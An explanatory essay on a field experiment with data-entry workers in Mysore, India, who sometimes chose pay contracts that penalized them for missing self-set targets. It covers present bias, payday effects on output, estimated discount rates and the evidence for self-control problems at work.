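# "Self-Control at Work": why data-entry workers chose contracts that could only pay them less

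## What a dominated contract is and why choosing one is a puzzle

On some working days, employees of a data-entry office in Mysore, in southern India, could choose between two pay contracts. The first paid a fixed sum for every item they typed correctly. The second paid the same sum per item if they reached a daily target, which they set themselves, and half as much if they fell short. For the same output, the second contract never paid more than the first, and it paid less if the worker missed the target. Workers still chose it 36 percent of the time when they were present to choose. The economists Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), who ran this 13-month field experiment, explain the choice in *Self-Control at Work* as an attempt by workers to make themselves work harder later. People who expect to slack, and would rather not, may welcome a penalty for slacking.

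### The office and the two contracts

Mysore is a hub for data entry. The researchers used an existing firm's office space, software and procedures, but designed and managed the experiment themselves. Workers read scanned images and typed the information into fields on a screen, and the software showed them their own output after about 15 minutes. To measure accuracy, the firm compared two separate entries of the same data, and quality-control staff checked any discrepancies by hand.

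The firm recruited as it usually did, through walk-in applications, posters and announcements in the surrounding villages. Applicants had to be at least 18 and have finished tenth grade. The workers were on average 24 years old and had 13 years of education. About three-quarters were men, and two-thirds had used a computer before. Many commuted by bus or train, some travelling up to two hours each way. The firm hired them for a single fixed engagement and gave no reference letters at the end.

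These were full-time jobs that paid the same as or slightly more than other local data-entry firms, so the contracts governed the workers' ordinary earnings, which strengthens the evidence. Kaur and colleagues contrast their setting with an earlier experiment on self-imposed deadlines, in which university students proofread texts over three weeks for at most $10.

Under the ordinary terms, which served as the control contract, workers earned a piece rate of Rs 0.03 for each accurate field, whatever the day's output. They also received a flat Rs 15 for each day they turned up, about 8 percent of total pay. Average output was roughly 5,300 fields a day, or Rs 159 in piece-rate earnings. The office paid wages weekly, so workers usually received the money for a day's typing some days later.

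One contract dominates another if it pays at least as much at every level of output and more at some. The contract with a target is the dominated one. If the target is 5,000 fields, a worker who types 6,000 earns Rs 180 under either contract, before the daily fee. A worker who types 4,900 earns Rs 147 under the control contract but only Rs 73.50 under the dominated contract, because the half rate applies to the whole day's output. The effect on incentives is concentrated at the target. Going from 4,900 fields to 5,000 raises pay by Rs 3 under the control contract and Rs 76.50 under the dominated one.

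It is puzzling that anyone would choose the dominated contract, because a worker who wants to type 5,000 fields can do so under the control contract. If she still thinks the last few hundred fields are worth the trouble that afternoon, she will type them without a target. If she has changed her mind by then, the target makes her choose between doing work she would rather skip and losing a lot of pay. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2010) wrote in *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, an early report on pilot data, that time-consistent workers should always choose a target of zero, which guarantees them the full piece rate and is the same as the control contract.

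The argument shows only that such a worker never *prefers* the dominated contract. If she were certain of typing 5,000 fields, a target of 2,000 would not reduce her pay, and she might choose it out of indifference. But a network failure or sudden illness could leave her short of even a low target, so choosing one carries a small risk of lower pay with no chance of higher pay. She has a positive reason to choose a target only if she expects her judgement in the afternoon to differ from her judgement in the morning, and wants the morning one to prevail.

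### Impatience and inconsistency

Economists use a discount function to describe how people weigh the present against the future. The function gives pleasure or effort a weight that depends on how far off it is. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so if the daily factor is δ (delta), something t days away has weight δ^t.

Even extreme impatience gives an exponential discounter no reason to choose a dominated contract. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* gives an example in which a person must choose, on February 1, between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours of it on April 15. If she discounts by 1 percent a day, eight hours a fortnight later are equivalent to about 6.95 hours on the earlier date, so she prefers to wait. She still prefers to wait when April 1 comes, because the two dates are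 still a fortnight apart and a fortnight's delay always reduces the weight she gives the task by the same proportion. She therefore carries out her plan, even though she is impatient.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that most people would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but would put the work off on the morning of April 1. This is time inconsistency, which means ranking the same options differently as they draw near, without having learned anything new. The last condition is essential. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, define consistency in terms of preferences that already allow for circumstances, so a person who planned to exercise but stays at home with a twisted ankle has not been inconsistent.

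The formal link between discounting and consistency goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz showed that if the weight on an event depends on its distance from today, a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it only if the discount rate is constant. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person still chooses to divide spending between those years in the same way. If the rate is not constant, the relative weights change over time and the old plan stops being the best one.

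The departure that matters for the Mysore experiment is present bias, the extra weight people give to costs and benefits that are immediate. Its simplest form is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies everything later than now by one additional factor, β (beta), below 1. If u₀ is today's satisfaction, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, a person values the whole stream as

u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

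When beta is 1, this is exponential discounting. Suppose instead that beta is 0.8 and delta is 1, so there is no other discounting. In February both tasks are in the future, so beta shrinks them equally and she prefers the seven-hour task to the eight-hour one. On April 1 the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight hours are still in the future and count as 6.4, so she postpones.

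A sophisticated person foresees her own present bias. A naive person has the same bias but believes that tomorrow she will act as she now wishes, and others are aware of the bias but underestimate it. Only people with some awareness have a use for commitment, which means restricting or penalizing one's own later choices in order to change them. Strotz wrote of a person "contriving a penalty for his future self". Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modeled a restriction instead, in which a consumer holds wealth in an asset that takes one period to sell, so she can't spend it on impulse. A fully naive worker in Mysore would have slacked and still turned down the dominated contract, because she would not have expected to slack.

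### How a target changes the day's work

Kaur and colleagues put these ideas into a model of a working week. Economists often treat a time-inconsistent person as a series of selves, each of whom chooses by the person's preferences at one moment. In this model, the planning self chooses the contract, either the evening before or on arrival in the morning, and the working self then decides how hard to type.

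The planning self and the working self both dislike effort, find each additional unit more unpleasant than the one before, and expect to be paid later, on payday. For the planning self, effort and pay are both in the future, so the discount for not being immediate applies to both and cancels out. For the working self, the effort is happening now and counts in full, while the pay is still discounted, so she stops sooner than the planning self would like. With exponential discounting, the two selves would weigh effort against pay identically, because the time between them is the same from either point of view, and there would be no disagreement for a target to resolve.

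According to the paper's second proposition, a sophisticated, time-inconsistent worker strictly prefers the dominated contract. She sets the target above the effort her working self would supply unprompted, since a lower target would change nothing, but no higher than the effort her planning self wants.

The working self could still miss the target and accept half pay, so the proposition depends on her having a reason to comply. At the point where she would naturally stop, she is almost indifferent between stopping and doing slightly more. Meeting a target just above that point is therefore a tiny sacrifice for her, while missing it would lose her a large lump of pay, so there is always some such target she will meet. The planning self then raises the target until it reaches the planning self's preferred effort or the highest level the penalty can enforce.

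As a numerical example, let output equal effort, e, let pay be 1 per unit, and let the cost of effort be e⁴/4. When the researchers in Mysore randomly varied the piece rate after the contract trials, a 33 percent rise in the rate increased output by 11 percent, which implies an exponent of 4 in this family of cost functions. Let beta be 0.8, with no other discounting, and let pay arrive on a later day than the work.

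The planning self wants the effort e that maximizes e − e⁴/4. The marginal cost of effort is e³, which equals the pay of 1 per unit of effort when e is 1. The working self maximizes 0.8e − e⁴/4, so she stops when e³ reaches 0.8, at an effort of 0.928. If an effort of 0.928 corresponds to the average day's 5,300 fields, the planning self wants about 5,710.

Now the planning self sets a target of 1, with half pay below it. If the working self meets the target, she gets 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.550. If she gives up on it, her best choice at half pay is an effort of 0.737, where e³ = 0.4, and she gets 0.221, so she meets the target.

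| Situation | Effort | Value to the working self | Value to the planning self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control contract | 0.928 | 0.557 | 0.743 |
| Target of 1, met | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| Target of 1, abandoned | 0.737 | 0.221 | 0.295 |

The planning self's values leave out beta because it multiplies all of them equally. At these numbers, the threat of half pay could enforce an effort of up to about 1.37, and it would fail to enforce a target of 1 only if beta were below roughly 0.31. A time-consistent worker with the same costs would supply an effort of 1 without a target and gain 0.750. Setting herself a target of 1.1 would reduce her gain to 0.734.

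Output in the example rises by 7.7 percent. The second proposition also sets an upper limit on such a rise. The limit is the responsiveness of output to the piece rate, here one third, times the gap between the two selves' valuations, which for quasi-hyperbolic discounting is 1/β − 1, or 0.25. That gives 8.3 percent, an approximation slightly above the exact figure. Kaur and colleagues use the limit in reverse, inferring from an observed rise in output the smallest inconsistency that could have produced it.

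But the planning self gains little, as her net value rises only from 0.743 to 0.750. The extra 410 or so fields earn her about Rs 12 a day, and the additional effort offsets about Rs 11 of that, leaving a little over one rupee. If she narrowly missed the target, she would lose about Rs 86, so a 1.5 percent chance of missing it through bad luck, after doing all the work, is enough to cancel the benefit.

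The model leaves out bad luck, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that shocks make the dominated contract less attractive to everyone, including workers who would otherwise want it. Strotz thought that risk and uncertainty were the reason people do not bind themselves more often. A worker with a self-control problem could therefore sensibly refuse the contract on many days, so her refusal is weak evidence that she has no such problem. The risk of shocks also makes it harder to attribute other workers' acceptance to a large and obvious benefit.

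### Why an employer would care

The experiment is also meant to contribute to the theory of employment. Agency theory is about how to pay people whose effort is hard to observe. In the standard version, the employer protects workers from risk by making pay depend only partly on output. Workers then receive only part of what their effort produces, so they work less hard than the employer would like, a problem known as moral hazard. Tying pay more closely to output would make them work harder but expose them to more risk, for which they would want compensation.

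Self-control problems change this bargain, because a present-biased worker also works less hard than she wanted to the day before. When she and the firm agree on terms for future work, both want more effort from her, so she may accept a stronger incentive without being compensated for it. The dominated contract is the extreme case, since it adds a penalty and offers nothing in return. Self-control problems narrow the conflict of interest but don't eliminate it, because the firm may still want more effort than the worker does, even when she is planning ahead.

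Kaur and colleagues think work differs in this way from other settings for self-control, such as saving or smoking. In those settings, people can't commit themselves until someone creates a new product, which will happen only if enough customers ask for it. An employer already controls pay and working hours, and loses money directly when workers slack. Fixed hours, minimum output requirements and bonuses for meeting targets could all serve as commitment, but they can have other purposes too. A worker who likes a bonus scheme, for example, may just like the bonus. The researchers therefore used a dominated contract, which has no bonus. They do not recommend it to firms as the best way to pay people.

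## Present bias in effort: the evidence from paydays

The model of the planning self and the working self also predicts how effort changes over the pay week for workers who have no target. The office paid wages one evening a week, so workers waited almost a week to be paid for typing done the day after a payday, but only hours for typing done on payday. A worker who discounts delayed pay should therefore work least just after one payday and hardest just before the next.

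### Why the size of the rise matters

Suppose payday is d days away, and let D(d) be the weight a worker gives today to something that will happen d days from now. She types until a little more effort would cost her as much as it earns, with the piece rate multiplied by D(d). When payday comes a day closer, D(d) goes up, and she responds as she would to a raise of the same proportion. The first proposition in the model by Kaur and colleagues expresses this as an equation:

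percentage rise in output from one day to the next = elasticity × percentage rise in D

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the piece rate goes up by 1 percent.

Exponential discounters also work harder as payday approaches, so a rise in output is not enough to show present bias. But standard estimates put exponential discounting at about 5 percent a year, or 0.013 percent a day. At the Mysore elasticity of one third, six days of discounting at that rate would raise output by less than 0.03 percent, or between one and two fields on an average day. A rise large enough to see within a week means workers discount far more steeply over days than economists usually find over years.

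A pressing need for money does not change this prediction. A worker who badly needs her wages has a reason to work hard all week, but not to work harder on the last day than on the first, because she receives the pay for both days on the same evening.

### Three paydays in one office

The researchers randomly assigned workers to three groups, which the firm paid on Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday evening for the previous seven days' work. On any Tuesday, one group was at its payday, another was two days away from it and the third was four days away. Comparing workers on the same date separates the effect of payday from the effect of the day of the week. If the firm had paid everyone on Saturdays, a rise in output towards the end of the week might have been due to the day of the week rather than payday.

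The main analysis covers 102 workers and 8,423 worker-days, from the eight months in which the payday and contract experiments ran together. It controls for differences between workers, dates and computer seats. Workers typed 215 more fields on paydays than on other days, about 4 percent of the average. This understates the change over the pay week, because the other days include those just before payday, when workers were also busy. The table therefore compares each day with days that fall six or more days before payday.

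| Days until payday | Extra fields | Extra earnings (Rs) | Extra attendance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 176 | 5.91 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 332 | 10.15 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 374 | 11.82 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 417 | 13.54 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 539 | 17.19 | 5.3 |
| Payday | 428 | 14.09 | 7.7 |

The 428 extra fields on payday are 8 percent of average output, about the same as the increase associated with an additional year of education in this sample. Chance could account for the small differences five days before payday, but not for the output gains on the later days.

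Output dipped slightly on payday itself, probably because workers had to stop at least 20 minutes early to collect their wages before catching a bus or train. They earned about Rs 27 an hour both on payday and on the day before. Their payday earnings were Rs 3 lower than the previous day's, and another 20 minutes of work would have more than covered the difference by bringing in Rs 9.

Much of the rise comes from higher attendance. The average of 5,337 fields counts absent workers as producing nothing, and workers were present 88 percent of the time, so a worker who came in typed about 6,060 fields. At that rate, the extra attendance on payday adds about 470 fields, which could explain the whole gain. On the day before, it adds about 320 of the 539 extra fields. This arithmetic is rough because the output estimates adjust for recent output and the attendance estimates do not. People who come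 in only because payday is near may also be slower than average. Still, the payday effect partly reflects workers' decisions about whether to come in.

Output starts rising days before payday, when there was no pay to collect, so Kaur and colleagues argue that workers weren't coming in merely to collect their pay. The same pattern counts against the idea that workers just took the day after payday off. Such absences would lower output on that day, but would not make it keep growing from five days before payday to the day before.

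### Were workers aiming for a weekly sum?

A worker with a weekly earnings target of, say, Rs 1,000 may rush to catch up before payday if she has fallen behind, even if she doesn't discount the future at all. Kaur and colleagues tested this idea using the contract experiment, which raised some workers' output on randomly chosen days. A worker with a weekly target should ease off after an unusually good day, but output did not fall the next day.

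A worker who is ahead of her weekly target should also ease off more when payday is close, because she has fewer days left to adjust. The researchers found no sign of this either. Finally, if workers aim for the same total each week, their totals should vary less between pay weeks than between seven-day periods that start on an arbitrary day, but they didn't. These tests make it hard to attribute the payday effect to weekly targets.

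### From 8 percent a week to 4 percent a day

To turn the payday effect into a discount rate, the researchers needed to know how strongly output responds to pay. They measured this in a wage experiment after the contract trials. Each worker earned the usual rate on five days and Rs 0.04 per field on five others, in random order. Output rose 11 percent when pay rose 33 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.33.

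The calibration then takes two steps:

0.08 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.013, the proportional rise in output per day

0.013 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.04, the proportional rise in D per day

So the weight on pay grows by about 4 percent with each day closer to payday. If that rate held at every distance, a year's delay would divide the value of a payment by 1.04³⁶⁵, or about 1.65 million. That corresponds to an annual discount rate of about 165 million percent. The paper prints the rate as 1.65 × 10⁶ percent, which is too low by a factor of 100.

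The estimate of the daily discount rate is imprecise because the wage experiment supplied only 550 worker-days. Its margin of error allows an elasticity from about 0.19 to 0.49, which implies a daily rate from roughly 7 percent at the low end to 2.7 percent at the high end. Even 2.7 percent a day compounds to a factor of more than 16,000 over a year. To reconcile the payday effect with discounting of 5 percent a year, the elasticity would have to be about 100, so that a 1 percent raise more than doubled output.

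Kaur and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Output depends partly on luck, and the elasticity may differ at other levels of pay. Some workers may also have been able to save or borrow, and so cared less about exactly when they were paid. Those workers should show a smaller payday effect, which makes the size of the average effect more surprising.

### From steep discounting to present bias

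A discount rate of 4 percent a day does not by itself show present bias. A worker who applied that rate to every day of delay, near or distant, would be extremely impatient but time-consistent, and her output within a single pay week would look much like that of the workers in Mysore.

The case against constant discounting therefore depends on what people do over longer periods. Some workers in the experiment asked management to withhold their earnings for weeks at a time to help them save for large purchases. At a constant discount rate of 4 percent a day, wages delayed by three weeks would lose more than half their value to them. The request makes more sense if workers discount steeply over the next few days and much less steeply after that. However, "Self-Control at Work" does not link these requests to the workers with the largest payday effects.

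A hyperbolic discount function falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. If the weight on something t days away were 1/(1 + 0.04t), a six-day delay would matter about as much as it did in Mysore, but a year's delay would divide the value by about 16, instead of the 1.65 million implied by a constant 4 percent a day. Kaur and colleagues note that laboratory estimates based on hyperbolic discounting run from 1 to 3 percent a day over short delays, much closer to their result than the usual 5 percent a year.

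The quasi-hyperbolic model fits less well. If "now" means today, beta discounts pay one day away as much as pay six days away. With a beta of 0.8 and no other discounting, output should stay flat until payday and then jump by 7.7 percent. The size is about right, but output had already risen by 332 fields four days before payday. Kaur and colleagues conclude that quasi-hyperbolic models do not describe their data well. Individual workers' output could still jump while the average rose gradually if "now" lasted a day for some workers and several days for others, but that would no longer be the simple model.

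The data also don't confirm the hyperbolic alternative in detail. If discounting is steepest over the shortest delays, the daily gains should get larger as payday approaches. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether they do, since a straight line or a curve bending either way would fit. The payday results establish steep discounting over a few days quite firmly. Inferring present bias is reasonable, but it relies on evidence from outside the pay week.

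Workers' output rose by 8 percent in the week before major festivals, which bring large, predictable expenses. Because each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, a worker who planned ahead would spread the extra typing over many weeks instead of cramming it into one. The festival result is weaker evidence of present bias than the payday result, because the researchers could not assign festivals at random and people who expect to miss work during the celebrations have a reason to do more beforehand even if they are not present-biased.

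### Does cash in hand make people slack?

Two of the researchers from Mysore later helped run an experiment which found that workers produced more after receiving cash. This is evidence against another possible explanation for low output in the days after payday, that people who have just been paid feel less need to work.

Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues studied 408 men in rural Odisha, in eastern India, who stitched leaves into disposable plates for two weeks (*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, 2024). The work was in the lean season, when farm jobs are scarce, and paid a daily wage plus Rs 3 per plate. The researchers randomly chose some workers to receive their earnings to date on the eighth or ninth day, while the rest waited until the twelfth. The early payment averaged over Rs 1,400, almost a month's usual wages at that time of year.

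Output among the men paid early rose by 6.9 percent relative to the others, starting the next day. It rose by 13 percent among the poorer half of the workers and did not detectably change among the rest. The men used much of the money to repay loans and buy household goods. The poorer workers also made fewer mistakes, which the researchers measured by counting leaves, stitches and the holes left by pulled-out stitches. The researchers attribute at least part of the gain to better concentration once money worries had eased.

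The Odisha experiment does not contradict the finding that output in Mysore was lowest just after payday, because Kaur and colleagues designed it to keep the payday effect out. Typing on a Mysore payday earned money that same evening, whereas plates made in Odisha on the day of the early payment did not count towards it. After that payment, the men had different amounts of cash, but all of them would be paid for their next plate on the same final payday. Kaur and colleagues state that their Odisha study cannot test for payday effects like those in Mysore.

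Part of the Odisha experiment comes close to such a test. On the fifth day, the men learned when they would be paid. For plates made over the next few days, the men due early payment would get their money three or four days sooner than the others. Men who steeply discounted future pay should have worked harder in response, but the estimated effect was 0.014 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

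This null result is weak evidence about discounting, because output in Odisha barely responded to incentives. In separate rounds, doubling the piece rate from Rs 2 to Rs 4 raised output by 0.040 standard deviations, or roughly 2.5 percent. With the Mysore elasticity, the increase would have been about 26 percent. Piece-rate earnings made up only about a fifth of the men's pay, compared with more than nine-tenths in Mysore. If the men had discounted pay by 4 percent a day, being paid three or four days sooner would have raised their output by less than 0.01 standard deviations, an effect several times smaller than the margin of error.

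The two findings are therefore compatible, and cash may have hidden some of the payday effect in Mysore. If having money helped workers there concentrate, it would have raised output just after payday, when the next wages were furthest away, and the measured rise of 8 percent would understate the effect of delay. The understatement could be small, however, because the Odisha workers averaged fewer than five years of schooling, far less than the Mysore workers, and received a much larger sum relative to their usual earnings.

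More frequent pay, which both experiments might seem to support, could make it harder for people to control their spending. Kaur and colleagues point out that someone who is paid weekly but owes rent monthly may spend too much before the rent is due. In Mysore, the experiment's nine managers, who earned fixed salaries, chose to be paid monthly instead of weekly.

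## What workers chose and what it did to their output

Steep discounting can explain why workers typed more as payday approached, but not why anyone would choose a contract that could pay them less but never more. The contract experiment, which ran alongside the payday experiment, is therefore the more direct test of time inconsistency.

### Four treatments in random order

Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every worker to one of four treatments:

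- the control contract
- the dominated contract, with a target that the researchers imposed
- a choice of target on arrival that morning
- a choice of target the evening before

A worker with a choice could always refuse the dominated contract by setting a target of zero. Over every 8 or 12 working days, each worker spent exactly a quarter of those days in each treatment. Everyone learned their treatment the evening before, so those who would choose in the morning had as much notice as those who chose that evening. During training, every worker had spent two days on the dominated contract, one with a low target and one with a medium target.

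For most of the experiment, the imposed targets were 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 fields. In the first month, output under the control contract fell short of these levels about 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time. The researchers introduced the highest target only after output had grown, and they raised all three by 1,000 in the last month. The imposed targets provide a comparison for the targets workers set themselves, but they do not test the model, because the threat of losing half a day's pay could make anyone work harder.

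### How often workers set a target

Workers set a target above zero in 36 percent of offers when they were present both that day and the day before. Counting absences as refusals lowers take-up to 28 percent. *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, gives only the lower figure. In 2010, Kaur and colleagues reported take-up of 35 percent in pilot data.

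Workers differed widely in how often they set a target. Sixteen percent never did. The quarter who set targets least often did so less than 10 percent of the time, and the quarter who set them most often did so at least 60 percent of the time. Most of the Mysore workers set targets some of the time, whereas in the model, which leaves out luck, each worker sets one either always or never. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the risk of missing a target changed from day to day with the speed of the network, the difficulty of the documents and events at home.

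In the pilot data, workers seated near a colleague with above-average productivity typed 5 percent more and were 5 percentage points less likely to set a target, perhaps because a fast neighbour motivated them enough without one. However, J-PAL reports that they were 5 points more likely to set a target, so the direction of this effect is uncertain.

Workers set low targets. The average was 759 fields counting refusals and absences as zero, which works out to about 2,700 on the occasions when a worker did set a target. Even 2,700 is roughly half of average output, whereas in the model a target has an effect only if it exceeds what the worker would have typed anyway. Kaur and colleagues explain this discrepancy by the risk of a network slowdown. A cautious worker with a target of 2,700 may type fast from the start to pass it before the network slows, then carry on as usual because she still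 earns money for every further field.

"Self-Control at Work" estimates that workers would have missed their chosen targets on 9.1 percent of days under the control contract, so the targets did put some pay at risk. But the lowest imposed target, which was higher than the average chosen one, had no detectable effect on output. If low chosen targets raised output, it was probably because the workers who chose them were unusually responsive. Some workers also chose targets much higher than average, and those may account for part of the gain.

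### The gain in output and the 18 percent bound

Having the option to set a target raised output by 120 fields a day, or 2 percent, compared with the control contract. Accuracy did not change. The 2 percent is an average over everyone who had the option, including those who turned it down. If the option made no difference to people who refused it, the whole gain came from the 36 percent of offers that workers accepted, and output on those days rose by about 6 percent.

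Kaur and colleagues use this figure to estimate how far the workers departed from time consistency. Under the model's second proposition, dividing the rise in output by the elasticity gives the smallest inconsistency that could have produced it:

0.06 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.18

When workers chose a contract, they valued pay relative to effort at least 18 percent more than they did while typing. This figure is a lower bound because the threat of half pay may not have made them work as hard as they had wanted to when choosing. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, it corresponds to a beta of at most 0.85. The firm would have had to raise the piece rate by 18 percent to get the same increase in output.

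The bound is imprecise because the estimate of 120 fields has a margin of error of about 116. That margin alone allows a bound anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 37 percent, and error in the elasticity adds further uncertainty. The bound also depends on which take-up rate is used. Average output counts absent workers as producing nothing, so it may be more consistent to divide by the 28 percent take-up rate, which includes absences. The rise in output on days with a target would then be about 8 percent, and the bound about 24 percent.

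### Why imposed targets did not raise earnings

Imposed targets also raised output, and higher targets raised it more, but workers gained little from the extra typing. The table compares each treatment with the control contract. Its estimates come from analyzing all four treatments together, so the figures for chosen targets differ slightly from the 120 fields above.

| Treatment | Extra fields | Their value at the full piece rate (Rs) | Extra earnings (Rs) |
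|---|---|---|---|
| Choice the evening before | 150 | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Choice that morning | 73 | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| Lowest imposed target | 3 | 0.09 | −1.55 |
| Middle imposed target | 213 | 6.39 | 3.13 |
| Highest imposed target | 334 | 10.02 | 5.01 |

Workers who could choose their contract received nearly the full value of their extra output. Under the middle and highest imposed targets, workers lost about half of that value to penalties, and the remaining gain in pay could be due to chance. The gains from choosing in the morning could also be due to chance, but the gains from choosing the evening before could not.

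The difference comes from how often workers missed their targets. They missed the targets they had chosen on 2.6 percent of days, losing almost half an average day's earnings each time. They missed the three imposed targets, from lowest to highest, on 8.6, 11.3 and 14.1 percent of days. The imposed targets were not adjusted for a worker's speed or her computer, while a worker setting her own target could allow for both.

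Workers missed their targets 2.6 percent of the time, well below the 9.1 percent that Kaur and colleagues predicted for the same targets under the control contract. They apparently worked harder on days when they would otherwise have fallen short, as we would expect if they were using the targets to commit themselves to working.

### Workers with large payday effects

If the payday effect and the choice of a target both come from present bias, they should appear in the same people. To test this, Kaur and colleagues divided workers by whether their payday effect was above or below the average. Workers with larger effects were 13.8 percentage points more likely to set a target, and their targets were 351 fields higher on average, counting a refusal to set one as a target of zero. They set a target on 43 percent of the days they were present.

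The option's effect on output was also 482 fields larger for workers with large payday effects than for other workers, a gap equal to 9 percent of average output. This 9 percent is the difference between the two groups, although Kaur and colleagues sometimes describe it as the gain to workers with large payday effects. The net gain for those workers was 395 fields, or about 7 percent. For other workers, the estimated effect was a loss of 69 fields, which is indistinguishable from zero.

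The distinction affects how large an inconsistency the researchers infer. From the 9 percent, they calculate that these workers typed 28 percent more when they took the contract, and that their inconsistency was at least 84 percent. Scaling both figures down to the net gain gives about 23 and 70 percent, which is still very large.

Much of the gain came from attendance, which the option raised by 4.4 percentage points in this group. These workers usually entered 5,581 fields when present, so the higher attendance accounts for about 245 of the 395 extra fields. Kaur and colleagues also find some increase in output among those who were at work.

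The measure of each worker's payday effect is noisy. The average worker was in the experiment for about 83 days, about 21 of them under the control contract, and only three or four of those were paydays. One unusually good or bad day could easily have moved someone from one group to the other. Such errors would have made the link with take-up look weaker than it is. They cannot have created it, because workers chose their targets on different days from those used to measure the payday effect.

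Noise is a more serious problem for the model's prediction that the contract should help less near payday, when workers slack less. In the group with large payday effects, the option raised earnings by about Rs 22 on ordinary days but appeared to lower them by about Rs 12 on paydays. Kaur and colleagues treat the decline as support for the model. But this group includes people who did well by chance on their few paydays under the control contract, so their earnings on other paydays would tend to be lower even if the option had no effect.

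In the group with small payday effects, the option appeared to help by Rs 12 more on paydays than on other days. The model does not predict this, but chance errors in sorting the workers would produce it. Also, neither group set targets less often on paydays. The link between payday effects and take-up is much better evidence than the change in the option's effect over the pay week.

### What changed with experience

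At first, workers with large payday effects set targets about as often as the other workers. After two months, they were 20.6 percentage points more likely to set one. Most of the gap opened because take-up among the other workers fell by almost 10 points. Take-up among workers with large payday effects rose by about 4 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The payday effect stayed the same, so workers seem to have learned from experience whether the contract was useful to them without overcoming the underlying self-control problem.

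Workers' reactions to missing a target fit this account. Those with small payday effects became 12 percentage points less likely to set a target in future, while those with large payday effects kept setting them as often as before. The group with large payday effects had taken more risk, missing 5.2 percent of their chosen targets compared with 0.8 percent in the other group.

Kaur and colleagues also suggest that some workers started out unaware of their own present bias and came to recognize it. A quarter of those with large payday effects set no targets in their first ten working days, and their take-up later rose by about 15 percentage points. This is weak evidence by itself, because take-up that starts at zero can only rise, but workers with small payday effects who had rarely set targets at first showed no such rise.

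### What surveys and cash choices predicted

At the end of the project, the researchers surveyed 70 workers about self-control. Three-quarters agreed that on some days they did not work as hard as they would like, and 73 percent agreed that rules against absence would be good because such rules would help them come to work. A combined score of their answers modestly predicted whether they set a target. Men who had tried and failed to give up drinking, smoking or chewing tobacco were 14 percentage points more likely to set one, but the estimate is imprecise. None of the survey measures predicted the payday effect.

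The researchers also gave 58 workers a standard laboratory test of time preference. A worker might choose between Rs 20 today and Rs 24 in three days, and then between the same sums in 14 and 17 days. Choosing the smaller sum in the first pair but the larger one in the second is a preference reversal, the usual sign of present bias. Workers reversed their preferences 17 percent of the time, but those who reversed more often were not detectably more likely to set a target and did not have larger payday effects. More impatient workers, however, gained more from having the option to set a target.

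Money may be the wrong thing to test, because a person who receives Rs 20 today can spend it later, but she can only put effort into typing while she types. Kaur and colleagues point to a laboratory experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which students showed present bias over work but not over cash. The weak results make it harder to identify present-biased workers with a questionnaire, but they don't undermine the link between the two kinds of behaviour in the same office.

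### The evening and the morning

The experiment did not confirm one of its main predictions, that workers would set more and higher targets the evening before than on the morning itself. The prediction assumes hyperbolic discounting, which implies that the further ahead a worker decides, the more effort she wants from herself. The researchers made this prediction in advance, in the abstract of their US National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on the website Grantome. They listed it as one of four and wrote that if all four held, the result would be clear evidence of self-control problems.

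On average, workers were 0.2 percentage points less likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning, and their targets were 18 fields lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the first difference is about ±2.4 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect a modest preference for deciding early. The researchers left this result out of their final grant report but included it in "Self-Control at Work".

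The failure does not by itself rule out present bias. In a quasi-hyperbolic model where "now" lasts only a few hours, a day's typing is still in the future both the evening before and on arrival that morning. Beta therefore applies equally at both times, and a worker would want the same target. This model could also produce an 18 percent gap between planning and working, but it would need another source of steep discounting to explain why output rose gradually over the days before payday.

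By contrast, under a smooth hyperbolic curve such as 1/(1 + 0.04t), which roughly matches the payday effect, a worker's judgement would change by less than 1 percent between the evening and the next day's work. That would make any difference between evening and morning too small to detect, but it would also be far too little inconsistency to account for the effect of the contracts.

Kaur and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they developed after seeing the result. In the evening, workers did not yet know how well the network would run or when they would get to the office. By the morning they knew more, so setting a target was less risky. The greater risk of committing early might have cancelled out its greater appeal.

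Workers waited from one second to more than five minutes for each new image, depending on the network, which affected some computers more than others. The researchers had the office managers ask workers which computers were most affected, but didn't tell the managers why. Working on one of these computers lowered output by 313 fields, or 6 percent, and workers assigned to them chose targets that were 134 fields lower on average.

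Workers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning on the less sensitive computers, as the model predicts, but 1.6 points less likely on the sensitive ones. The firm assigned seats at random, so this difference did not arise from different kinds of workers choosing different computers. The two figures average out at almost zero, which implies that roughly five-sixths of the offers went to workers at sensitive computers and that the predicted pattern appeared in only a small part of the data.

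Commuting gives a similar but weaker result. Some workers strongly agreed in the final survey that missing one bus or train could make them much later for work. They were about 4 percentage points less likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning. The other workers were 2.7 points more likely to set one in the evening, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike the computers, commutes were not random, and workers with difficult journeys may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

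The explanation is plausible, and the results for two separate sources of uncertainty are consistent with it. But the researchers looked for these divisions only after the main comparison had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results, which cannot count as a successful test of the original prediction.

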